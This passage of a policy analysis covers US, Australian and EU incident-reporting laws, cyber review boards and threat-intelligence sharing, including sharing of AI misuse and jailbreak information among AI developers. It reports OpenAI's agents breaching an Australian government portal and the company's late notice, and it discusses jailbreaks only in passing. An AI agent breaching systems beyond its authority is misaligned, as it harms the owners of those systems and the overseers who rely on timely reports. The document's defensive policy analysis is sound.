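Romanosky and colleagues applied the same idea to all 50 states, using consumers' reports to the FTC from 2002 to 2009, grouped into six-month periods. They adjusted for lasting differences between states, nationwide trends, income, unemployment and related laws. They estimated that notification laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. The FTC's data did not separate those thefts from ones that began in other ways, such as with a stolen wallet, so the researchers inferred the effect from all reports. They also checked whether states with more identity theft had adopted laws sooner, which could have distorted the result, and found no sign that they had.

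Kesari extended the data to 2020 and compared each state that adopted a rule with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier figures had followed a similar path. The estimates differ by the kind of rule.

| Rule | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify individuals | −5.55% |
| Notice to the attorney general or another state regulator | −9.58% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
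| Fixed deadline for notifying consumers | −9.32% |
| Individuals' right to sue | −3.40% |
| Notice if encrypted data are stolen with the key | −11.46% |
| No exception for low-risk breaches | +4.91% |

These percentages should not be added, since a state may adopt several rules at about the same time. The larger effects for notices to regulators and credit agencies make sense, because both have more expertise and resources than an individual who receives a letter. The increase in the last row is harder to explain. People who receive too many warnings may start to ignore them, a risk that critics raised early on. More letters could also lead more people to report identity theft even if it were no more common, but Kesari found little evidence for that.

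Other researchers disagree with parts of this. Sullivan and Maniff, whose 2016 study Kesari discusses, found that deadlines and encryption rules were associated with more identity theft. They used data ending in 2015 and a different statistical method. Vaaler and Greenwood found that identity theft fell from 2005 to 2010 but did not change significantly over the full period to 2019. The early laws may have helped most because national companies adapted to them everywhere, leaving less for later laws to improve. Consumers' reports are also an incomplete record of identity theft, so effects of a few percent are hard to measure.

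### Whether companies improve their security

Vaaler and Greenwood also found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states passed their laws, but they relied on a public list of breaches. As Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out, a notification law makes companies reveal breaches they would once have hidden, so the public count can rise even if security improves. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and 50 become public. If a law reduces the total to 80 but 50 still become public, the public count stays the same even though the law has prevented 20 breaches.

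In *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), by contrast, found significantly fewer breaches at companies subject to breach-notification laws, especially those that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. The companies were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and repair weak IT controls. These changes can be observed without counting breaches, so they make the fall in breaches more believable.

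Murciano-Goroff avoided the counting problem by looking at how companies maintained their websites. Archived web pages often record the version of the server software that delivered them, which made it possible to measure how quickly 213,810 companies had installed updates. California's law led companies based there to run software that was 1.8 to 2.8% newer, a gain of about ten days on average and about a month for the most popular websites. The improvement was small but useful, because companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach.

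The laws are also expected to work through embarrassment, as customers leave a company that loses their data. Hydari, Liang and Telang tested this in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), using the 2014 breach at Home Depot, a US chain of hardware stores, in which criminals stole 56 million payment card numbers. Over 20 weeks, they compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a rival Lowe's within three miles to 114 that did not. If customers were angry enough to leave, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business.

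The researchers found no evidence of a drop in sales or visits. Their sales estimate is imprecise, though, and by the usual statistical standard it can't rule out a drop of up to about 18%. The number of visits is better evidence because it rules out a drop of more than about 5%. The study covered one breach at one retailer, and its data included only debit card payments through one bank.

Notifying people of a breach can cost a company money for letters, call centres and lawsuits. Lopez (2025) describes a study led by Chandrani Chatterjee which found that breach-notification laws can also raise companies' borrowing costs. These costs give executives a reason to invest in security, but also to avoid notifying.

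### What the letters teach other companies

A notification law can help people protect themselves and hold companies to account even if no one learns from it how attacks work. None of these studies measured whether other companies learned from the notices.

California requires data-breach letters to use set headings, including "What Happened" and "What Information Was Involved". A recipient can use the information section to decide whether to freeze their credit file. A security team needs more detail about what happened than the letter may give, because a company can meet that requirement with a general description.

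Many companies now leave even the attack vector, the way the intruder got in, out of their breach notices. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) found that only 24% of US breach notices from the first half of 2026 gave details of it, the lowest share the center has recorded. The share was nearly 100% in 2020, according to Digital Transactions (2026).

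Home Depot's breach shows how details of an attack can help other defenders. In a press release in September 2014, the company warned of liabilities, litigation and repair costs. It later disclosed that the hackers had entered with a supplier's stolen login and then installed malware on its tills. Any other retailer could have acted on that by checking its own suppliers' access. The journalist Brian Krebs first reported the breach, before Home Depot acknowledged it.

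Notices help researchers count breaches, though with a delay and some duplication. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) found that 8,019 filings in 2025 described 4,080 separate breaches. The largest, at the health payments company Change Healthcare, affected 192.7 million people, and the final notice came 20 months after the attack.

The fear of lawsuits that discourages written forensic reports also helps explain why the letters contain so little detail. A company must send them early, often before investigators have finished, and potential plaintiffs learn from them that they may have a claim. Kesari notes that breach lawsuits rose sharply after California adopted a new privacy law. The decline in detail since 2020 also follows the Capital One ruling, but the timing alone does not show that the ruling caused it.

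Fear of lawsuits also affects whether a company notifies at all. Where the law exempts harmless breaches, the company that might be sued usually decides whether its own breach was harmless. Few executives go as far as those at Uber, who concealed a 2016 breach, but when the harm is uncertain, they can choose not to notify. According to Paubox's *Only 24% of breach notices now disclose the cause* (2026), the Identity Theft Resource Center advises companies to disclose attack vectors voluntarily and not to treat omitting them as risk management. A lawyer who expects a lawsuit would probably advise the opposite, because disclosure benefits other companies while the client bears the risk.

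### The freight company's letters

Suppose 300 of the current and former drivers whose details the intruder copied live in California. The company has 30 days from that Monday morning to write to them. It does not have to tell California's attorney general, because fewer than 500 residents were affected, but it has to check the rules in every other state where affected drivers live. Because the company is private, it does not have to make a public disclosure to investors.

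Under "What Happened", the letter might read, "An unauthorised person gained access to our network and copied certain files." It would then list driver's licence and social security numbers among the types of data copied, and probably offer free credit monitoring. The customers' contract rates are not personal information, so these laws don't entitle the customers to a letter, although their contracts might.

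The letter does not mention AI, partly because the duty to notify depends on whose data the intruder took, regardless of the tools used. The investigators also never confirmed their suspicion that a model had written the scripts, so the lawyer would not put it in writing. And drivers would take the same precautions whether a person or a model had written the code.

The AI developer flagged the intruder's account two weeks after the break-in, well within California's 30-day notification deadline. A call from the developer could have settled the question before the company sent its notification letters, but the company would still have had no duty to mention AI in them.

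If the company had encrypted the drivers' records and kept the key elsewhere, it would not have had to notify the Californians. That exemption is good for the drivers and encourages companies to encrypt. However, the intruder could still have used AI to steal the contract rates and demand a ransom, and no public notice would have recorded the attack.

### Who could be told when no personal data leak

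An AI developer that finds someone misusing its model normally has no duty under these laws either. The freight company's intruder used the model as a customer and did not break into the developer's own systems. The securities rule would apply only if the developer were a listed company and the misuse counted as a material incident for the developer itself. Merken and Scarcella describe a similar gap for dangerous behaviour that developers discover in testing. If the behaviour causes no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm and no industry rule applies, the developer may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly.

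The intended victims would benefit most from a warning. Each of the four other businesses in the freight company's case could have reset its passwords and searched its login records that day. A warning would also help a software maker if the attacker had found a flaw in its product, or a person whose voice or face a fraudster had copied. Other AI developers could watch for the same user. Most people could do little with an individual warning, though published totals would help them judge how common such attacks are.

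Breach-notification law offers a model for warning the targets of AI misuse. A payroll service that loses a client's data has to tell the client, even though it may never have dealt with the client's employees. A similar rule could require an AI developer to warn a business when one of the developer's users has attacked it or is preparing to. The developer would need to be reasonably sure of the target, because folder names can mislead and a false alarm could make a small company pay for an expensive investigation it doesn't need. The warning would have to reveal only enough of the user's conversation for the business to find the intruder.

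Such a warning could also trigger duties under existing law. California's duty to notify applies after a company discovers a breach or someone notifies it of one. If the developer told one of the four businesses that its employees' social security numbers had appeared in a user's files, that business would probably have to start preparing its own notification letters.

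## Confidential incident reports to government

The freight company's lawyer keeps the letters to drivers vague because anyone thinking of suing will read them. Confidential reporting to government is meant to avoid this problem. The organisation must quickly tell an agency what happened, and in return the law shields its report from public-records requests and lawsuits. The law may also limit how regulators can use the report against the organisation, which is called limited-use protection. The agency can then warn likely targets and publish what it learns without naming anyone.

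### The US reporting act of 2022

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Until then, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), the government had relied on victims to volunteer information, and several attacks, including the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, had made this look inadequate.

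The act gives an organisation 72 hours to report a serious incident to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, starting when the organisation reasonably believes the incident has happened. Under the U.S. Code, CISA cannot require that report any sooner. The organisation has 24 hours to report a ransom payment and, according to JD Supra, must do so even if the attack itself was too minor to report.

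Congress left CISA to decide which organisations must report and which incidents are serious enough. LexBlog lists 16 sectors that the act might cover, including transport, healthcare and finance. The Department of Homeland Security's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) would cover organisations in those sectors if they exceed the federal size limits for small businesses, along with some smaller ones. CISA estimated that the rules would cover about 316,000 organisations. They would have to report an incident that substantially compromised their data or networks, seriously affected safety or disrupted their business. They would also have to report break-ins through a supplier, such as a cloud provider.

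In return, the report is exempt from federal and state public-records laws, and CISA must treat it as the company's proprietary information if the company asks, under U.S. Code provisions that also cover voluntary reports. Plaintiffs cannot obtain the report through discovery or use it as evidence, nor can they do so with drafts and other documents that the company created solely to prepare it. This protection is more predictable than legal privilege because it does not depend on a judge's view of why the company hired its investigators. But it covers only those documents, so plaintiffs can still ask for the login records and for a forensic report that the company also used to plan repairs.

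The U.S. Code also bars federal, state and local governments from regulating or punishing a company based on information they obtained "solely" through its report to CISA. A regulator that learns the same facts from a breach notice can still act on them.

If an organisation fails to report an incident, the U.S. Code allows CISA to request information from it and to issue a subpoena if it does not answer. CISA may give what it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors and regulators, so a company that hides an incident risks losing much of the protection it would have had by reporting.

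CISA must publish quarterly reports with aggregated, anonymised findings and recommendations, and must look for ways to let academics and companies use the data for research, according to the text in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*.

The mandatory part of this arrangement is not yet in force. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still pending on 10 November, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily and ask for protection under a separate programme for critical infrastructure information.

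It is also unclear whom the final rule will cover. Many comments on the draft asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, published by the law firm Wiley Rein in October 2026, notes that the government has not released the new text. Nobody can yet measure whether the US bargain leads to better reports.

### Australia and the European Union

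Since 30 May 2025, Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 has required businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million, and certain operators of critical infrastructure, to report ransom payments to the government within 72 hours. The report must cover the attack, the demand, the payment and any exchanges with the attacker.

Australian agencies may use such a report to help the victim or respond to the attack, but generally not to pursue the business for breaking the law, unless the case is criminal or concerns the reporting duty itself. The act gives similar protection to information that victims volunteer to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the official who leads the response to major incidents.

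A finance manager can apply Australia's turnover test in a minute during a crisis, whereas the US draft requires a company to check its sector, its size and the severity of the attack. However, the Australian duty to report ransoms covers only victims who pay. Businesses with good backups are less likely to need to pay, so the reports probably overrepresent badly prepared ones.

Under the EU's NIS2 directive, a company reports an incident in stages over a month. It sends an early warning, then a fuller notification, then a final report, by which time its investigators may know how the intruder got in.

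| | US act of 2022 | Australian act of 2024 | EU's NIS2 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Critical infrastructure organisations that the final rule covers | Businesses above A$3 million turnover, and some infrastructure operators | Mainly medium and large organisations in listed sectors |
| Trigger | A substantial incident, or a ransom payment | A ransom payment | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others |
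| Deadline | 72 hours for the incident, 24 hours for the payment | 72 hours | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, about a month more for the final report |
| Protection | No use in lawsuits, and limits on regulatory use | Limits on use in civil and regulatory cases | Notifying does not in itself increase liability |
| Status in late 2026 | Awaiting the final rule | In force | In force through national laws |

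NIS2 offers companies less legal protection, but it requires the authorities to provide information in return. The national response team must send the victim initial feedback, within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, and offer advice if asked. Every three months, governments send anonymised totals to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, including near misses that companies report voluntarily. ENISA must share its findings with national authorities every six months, but the directive sets no timetable for sharing them with companies.

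Under the Australian act, the freight company would have to report its $180,000 payment within 72 hours, because its turnover is far above A$3 million. In the United States, it currently doesn't have to report anything to CISA. The 2024 draft would probably cover it, since a haulier with 400 employees is likely to exceed $34 million in annual revenue, the federal limit for counting most trucking companies as small. It would then have to report the payment within 24 hours and probably the theft within 72, although its lawyer could argue that the incident was not substantial because the trucks kept running. Either government would hear about the attack more than a week before the AI developer flagged the intruder's account. If the developer then passed on the folder names it had found, an analyst could match them to the report and warn the other four businesses.

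### Reports that teach nobody anything

CISA needs people to do that matching. Around 1,000 workers have left the agency, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported the same month that the agency was about to replace many of them. New staff will need time to learn the work, and the mandatory reports could start arriving before they have learned it.

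On 9 November, CISA introduced a form that should make reports easier to compare. Victims are asked to describe the attack in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, so that two companies that saw the same technique record it the same way. They are also asked whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, but these four categories do not separate AI-assisted attacks from others. Unless the form has another question about AI, analysts will find such cases only when victims happen to mention it.

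The design of older reporting forms also matters for AI in other countries. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that reporting duties there run through channels borrowed from other regulatory regimes.

Victims may also have to report the same attack to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes for US utilities. The 2022 act tries to reduce this duplication by requiring any federal agency that receives an incident report to pass it to CISA within 24 hours, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §681g*. A company can also skip the CISA report if it has already given similar information to an agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said officials had given "a lot of attention"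 to fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

The ban on regulatory use does not apply, however, if a regulator expressly accepts the CISA report in place of its own. Filing a single report would then save the company time but give the regulator information it could use against the company, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to file separate reports.

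CISA could also cut the paperwork by raising the reporting threshold, but it would then lose many of the ordinary cases that show which attacks are common. The intruder in the freight company's case had at least four other targets. If each business decided that its own incident was too small to report, CISA could not tell that one person was behind them all. The act already leaves out near misses, because it requires reports only of attacks that endanger data or systems.

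Even when CISA analyses a report, its findings may reach other companies too late to help. A quarterly summary would not have reached the other four businesses in time, so CISA has to send urgent technical details separately, without revealing which company supplied them.

A report can also reach the wrong place when nobody has agreed where to send it. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of this in August. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to Australia's prime minister, the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government email inbox. Nobody had paid a ransom, so the 2024 act's payment rule would not have helped. A duty to report to a named recipient by a deadline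 could have shortened the delay after OpenAI learned of the breach, but not the two months before.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Reports filed within three days of an attack rarely explain why it succeeded, so the most serious cases need to be investigated afterwards. In the United States, the Cyber Safety Review Board was responsible for this. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its first members, from government and the private sector, joined in February 2022. The board reviewed a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a 2023 break-in at Microsoft.

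Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, considers the board's review of the Microsoft breach arguably its most significant. Greene led the team that drafted the order creating the board and later served on it, so this is an insider's judgement, but the review shows what an outside investigation can add. Hackers affiliated with China had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems used to confirm that a login was genuine. With it they could forge logins and read almost any email account on Microsoft's Exchange Online service, and they stole tens of thousands of emails from US government accounts.

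Microsoft said in September 2023 that the key had probably leaked in a file saved during a system crash. The board found that Microsoft had no evidence of such a file and still did not know how the hackers got the key. Microsoft corrected its published account in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. If Microsoft had instead filed a confidential report in September and nobody had questioned it, the government would have had the same unsupported explanation on file.

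The board published its findings in April 2024, concluding that the break-in was preventable and criticising Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The instruction was a substantial response to a board that could not fine the company or compel it to cooperate, though it does not prove that Microsoft's products became safer.

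The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. The memo ending their appointments cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", as SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports. The members never finished their review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into US telecommunications networks. A group of senators asked for the board's return that May, according to Senator Warner's office (2025).

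Nothing has replaced the board. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) found that the government had still not announced new members in November 2026. The executive order that created the board was still in place in September 2025, so the administration may be able to appoint members without waiting for Congress. Two bills would create successors that also investigate AI incidents, but both will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027.

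The old board had weaknesses. It could review only incidents that the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director assigned to it. Many members came from the technology industry and often had to step aside because of ties to the companies involved. The Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, Andrew Garbarino, complained in 2025 that the board had no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. Greene proposes letting the board add temporary voting members and giving it a limited power, controlled by officials outside the board, to compel cooperation.

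Australia established its equivalent, the Cyber Incident Review Board, in the 2024 act. The board can demand documents from a company that has refused a request for them. It can start a review only after the immediate response to an incident has ended, and its reports may not assign blame. The minister must approve the terms of each review, which limits the board's independence.

### The air-accident model

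Both boards borrow from air-accident investigation. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, publishes its view of the probable cause and recommends changes. It has subpoena power but cannot fine or prosecute anyone. People suing for damages cannot use its conclusions about the cause as evidence, although they can use much of the factual material its investigators collect.

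Airlines and manufacturers take part in NTSB investigations because the investigators need their engineers. The NTSB bars them from sending lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages. In the freight company's case, a lawyer from the insurer's panel directed the investigation.

Cyberattacks differ from plane crashes in ways that make this model harder to copy. Unlike an airline after a crash, the freight company can keep a theft quiet. A crash is usually over by the time investigators arrive, but an intrusion may still be under way. Greene warns that a review during a live intrusion would distract the people trying to stop it, and thinks the board should wait until they have contained the attack. There are also far too many intrusions to investigate them all, so Greene would reserve the board for those with a major effect on security or the economy, which would exclude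 the freight company's case.

This leaves long gaps between reviews, and an agency cannot easily keep skilled investigators idle for months. NTSB staff use these gaps to track whether companies have followed earlier recommendations, study accident trends and run training. A cyber board's staff could do similar work with CISA's reports, such as checking how often intruders still use old passwords.

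But using those reports could discourage companies from filing them. During the Salt Typhoon response in late 2024, companies, including victims, worried that CISA would pass what they told it to the board. Greene spent months assuring them it would not. He was astonished that companies were more comfortable giving sensitive information to criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than to CISA, whose sole mission is cyber defence. Greene now wants to move the board's staff out of CISA and bar the board from seeing what a victim tells any agency during an incident, unless the victim consents or the law already requires it. The board would then have to ask the company for the evidence again, and without the power to compel cooperation, it would have to accept a refusal.

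## Cyber threat-intelligence sharing

A company that hesitates to tell an agency about a break-in may still be willing to share one piece of evidence with other security teams, such as the intruder's IP address. It can do this within days, without explaining what went wrong or who was harmed. But companies mostly use this kind of sharing for details that other companies' computers can search for, whereas much of the evidence of AI misuse is text from conversations.

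### From one company's log to another's firewall

Suppose a freight company's investigators find an intruder's first login in the remote-access records. The entry contains a former employee's username, the time, the name of the file server and the internet address the intruder connected from. Another freight company can use only the address and the time, so the investigators remove the rest before sharing the entry.

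US law requires some of this removal. A company that wants legal protection for sharing must first remove personal details that it knows are not directly related to the threat. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, uses a phishing email as an example. The sender's address, the malicious link, the attachment and the subject line can usually stay, but the recipients' names usually have to go. Companies can still share some personal details. For example, if criminals send phishing emails from a hijacked account at a large company, other companies need the exact account name because they cannot block all of that company's email.

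The investigators then put the address into STIX, a standard format that security software can read. A STIX record specifies what to look for and from what date, and can include an expiry date and a confidence level. They also add a handling label from the Traffic Light Protocol. Red limits the information to the people in the exchange, amber to organisations that need it, and green to a wider community such as an industry. Clear allows anyone to publish it. The freight company chooses green.

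Next, the record goes to the industry's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which member companies exchange warnings. The centre removes the freight company's name, checks whether other members have seen the address and sends the record to all of them. Another freight company's firewall downloads the record and blocks the address without anyone there reading it.

Sharing an address can still take too long. If the investigators find it on Tuesday, the lawyer approves its release on Thursday and the centre sends it out on Friday, an intruder who rented a new server on Wednesday will get past the block. The expiry date matters because the hosting company may later give the old address to an innocent customer, whom the firewall would shut out. File fingerprints can become outdated even faster, since changing a single character in a file changes its fingerprint.

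An attacker's old IP address is still useful for finding past intrusions. Information about attackers' methods stays useful for longer, but a firewall cannot apply it automatically. Someone has to read advice such as "look for accounts that nobody cancelled" and act on it.

### The 2015 act

A cautious lawyer might object to sending the record at all, for fear of privacy claims, lawsuits or accusations of colluding with competitors. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove these fears. (The act has the same initials as the agency CISA.)

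Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, companies may share threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the federal government, even if another law would forbid it. Competitors who do so for cybersecurity purposes do not break antitrust law. Recipients must respect the sender's lawful restrictions. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* section requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing that complied with the statute. According to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), companies that share information with the government also keep their legal privilege, and regulators may not use the information for enforcement.

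Besides addresses, the protection covers methods of defeating a security control, which the U.S. Code (2024) includes in its definition of an indicator. The federal guidance gives the example of an engineering company that warns companies with similar files by describing the types of files an intruder stole. The freight company could therefore tell other hauliers that the intruder used a dormant account and targeted payroll records and contract rates.

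However, a company could not safely hand over everything. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Department of Justice warn that the full contents of a hacked computer's hard drive would probably fall outside the act. A company that shares with the federal government also generally has to use the channel run by DHS to get protection from lawsuits. Sharing does not count as filing an incident report.

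The act had a ten-year limit and expired on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, and it then lapsed again for several days (DWT, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). The next renewal, on 3 February, applied retroactively to the first lapse, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that had kept sharing during that lapse were therefore covered, though they could not have known this at the time. In September, a stopgap measure moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

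The act was still in force in early December. On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap bill to extend it (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The Trump administration and members of both parties support a longer renewal. Thirty-five business groups have asked for a ten-year renewal, which is in the House's defence bill but not the Senate's (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and wants the renewal to bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

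The lapses seem to have done less damage than some people feared. The Congressional Research Service briefing *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warned that sharing between companies might collapse without the act. But Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told reporters he had not seen "too much change". He also thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Daniel mostly sees companies that already share, so the alliance would find it harder to notice any loss of newcomers.

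### Why companies take more than they give

Legal protection makes sharing cheaper, but a company may still prefer to receive warnings without sending any. Suppose two hauliers, A and B, each decide whether to share what they learn from attacks. In this example, which uses invented figures, sharing costs the sender $30,000 a year in staff time and legal checks, and saves the other company $50,000 in losses.

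| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | Each gains $20,000 | A loses $30,000, B gains $50,000 |
| A stays silent | A gains $50,000, B loses $30,000 | Neither gains or loses |

A does better by staying silent whatever B does, because silence brings a larger gain if B shares and avoids a loss if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so both stay silent, although each would be $20,000 better off if both shared.

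Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed how sharing security information affects companies' spending on security in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). In their model, sharing lets a company reach the same level of security for less money. But each company also spends less on its own security when others share, so overall security can rise or fall. Without further incentives, each company tries to free-ride on what the others spend, and all invest too little.

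The 2015 act does not provide that incentive. If it cut the cost of sharing in the example to $10,000, A would gain $40,000 if both shared, but would still gain $50,000 by staying silent. The U.S. Code also protects companies from liability for not taking part, and gives federal agencies no power to make grants or contracts depend on sharing.

A sharing centre can make sharing the better option by cutting off members who contribute nothing, because a company would then gain nothing by staying silent while others shared. But a small haulier with no security staff may have little to contribute and need the warnings most. The centre could reasonably send such companies warnings anyway, provided they agree to pass on what they find after an attack.

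### How much the feeds contain

The US government runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free feed of cyber threat indicators. Each participant connects a server to the government's, which sends out indicators as they arrive. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, shows how use of the feed has changed.

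| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants halved between 2020 and 2021, when the act was fully in force, so legal uncertainty does not explain the fall. The inspector general criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit members.

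The volume depended heavily on a few contributors. It collapsed in 2022 after one federal participant stopped sharing. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from a single cybersecurity platform, which supplied 89% of the indicators in the feed's public collection and 83% of those in its federal collection. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been roughly 2 million. This concentration is consistent with free-riding by other participants, but the platform also pools data from its own customers, so it would have had more to send than most participants anyway.

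The number of indicators is also a poor measure of their value, since stale addresses offer no protection, however many are shared. An earlier review by DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020. In the later review, participants called the feed useful, but only 10 of the 135 the inspector general approached gave feedback, and those who like a service may be more willing to discuss it.

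Commercial feeds have gaps too. In *A Different Cup of TI?* (2020), Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading paid services and found almost no overlap between the two, or between either one and four large free feeds. Even for 22 attackers that both services tracked, the average overlap was 2.5 to 4%. When an indicator did appear in both, one service listed it about a month after the other on average, which could easily give an attacker time to move to another server.

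Such a small overlap suggests that each service sees only a small part of what attackers do, because two services that each saw most of it would find many of the same threats. The two services may also watch different customers and regions, which would reduce the overlap even if each covered its own area well. Either way, a company that buys one feed is probably missing most of what the other contains.

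### The agreement among AI developers

AI developers have their own sharing arrangement, a voluntary agreement from March 2025 that six members of the Frontier Model Forum are piloting. They share information about flaws such as jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), people who try to gain access to the models or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities in areas such as biological weapons, hacking and autonomous action.

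The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses:

- detecting threats
- developing models safely
- planning for incidents
- testing models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring for misuse
- finding weaknesses in a company's own systems

These limits make it safer for competitors to be candid, since a rival may not use what it learns to build a better product. But the nine permitted uses do not include warning an outside company that someone plans to attack it. Although the developer that finds the plan can still warn the target, a second developer that learned of the target through the agreement might first have to ask for permission.

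The Forum calls the first year's results promising. It reports "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" and practical resources for dealing with misuse, but gives no figures or examples, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the companies exchanged, how quickly the warnings arrived, which safeguards changed, or whether one member supplied most of the information, as happened with the federal feed.

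The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category, the typical delay and the number of safeguards that members changed, without revealing any jailbreaks. These figures would also help others judge whether the Forum is right to prefer voluntary exchange to broad reporting duties.

### Plans for an AI sharing centre

A body with wider membership could connect AI developers with the industries that attackers target. In July 2025, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* proposed such a body, an AI information-sharing centre led by the Department of Homeland Security.

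A year later, government and industry were still announcing new groups to do similar work. In July 2026 the White House said it would bring AI developers and essential services together to share information about software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The same day, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that includes the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). These overlapping plans suggest that the centre proposed in 2025 was not yet meeting the need.

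It is also unclear who would lead such a centre. A report in August urged the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026). Yet CISA was absent from the White House's AI task force in November. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

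Specialists want better sharing. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible work on AI security. Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The ranking reflects a small group's opinion, and some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers, a conflict of interest the report discloses.

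For now, developers can use CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025. It explains how to share information about AI-related security incidents through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies. CISA checks, analyses and anonymises what it receives before deciding how to respond, which can include identifying and notifying victims. That would help a developer that has found a list of targets but doesn't know whom to contact.

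The playbook is voluntary and excludes AI safety, which it defines to include risks to life, health and property. Its legal protections come from the 2015 act, which covers AI information only if that information qualifies as a threat indicator or defensive measure.

### What an AI misuse indicator could be

File fingerprints are of little use against attackers who use AI to rebuild their tools, as the Russian group in Anthropic's September 2026 report did. AI developers could instead share details of the attacker's account, requests or behaviour, but each has a weakness.

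| Possible indicator | Who could search for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Login address | AI developers, victims and security companies | It may belong to a shared network or a customer whose access key the attacker stole |
| Exact wording of a prompt | AI developers | Rewording defeats it, and it may contain private text |
| Method of getting past a safeguard | AI developers | It teaches other attackers if it leaks |
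| Order of tasks, such as writing login tools and then sorting stolen files | AI developers | Honest security testers do some of the same things |
| Script the model wrote | Victims and security companies | The model can write a different version for the next target |

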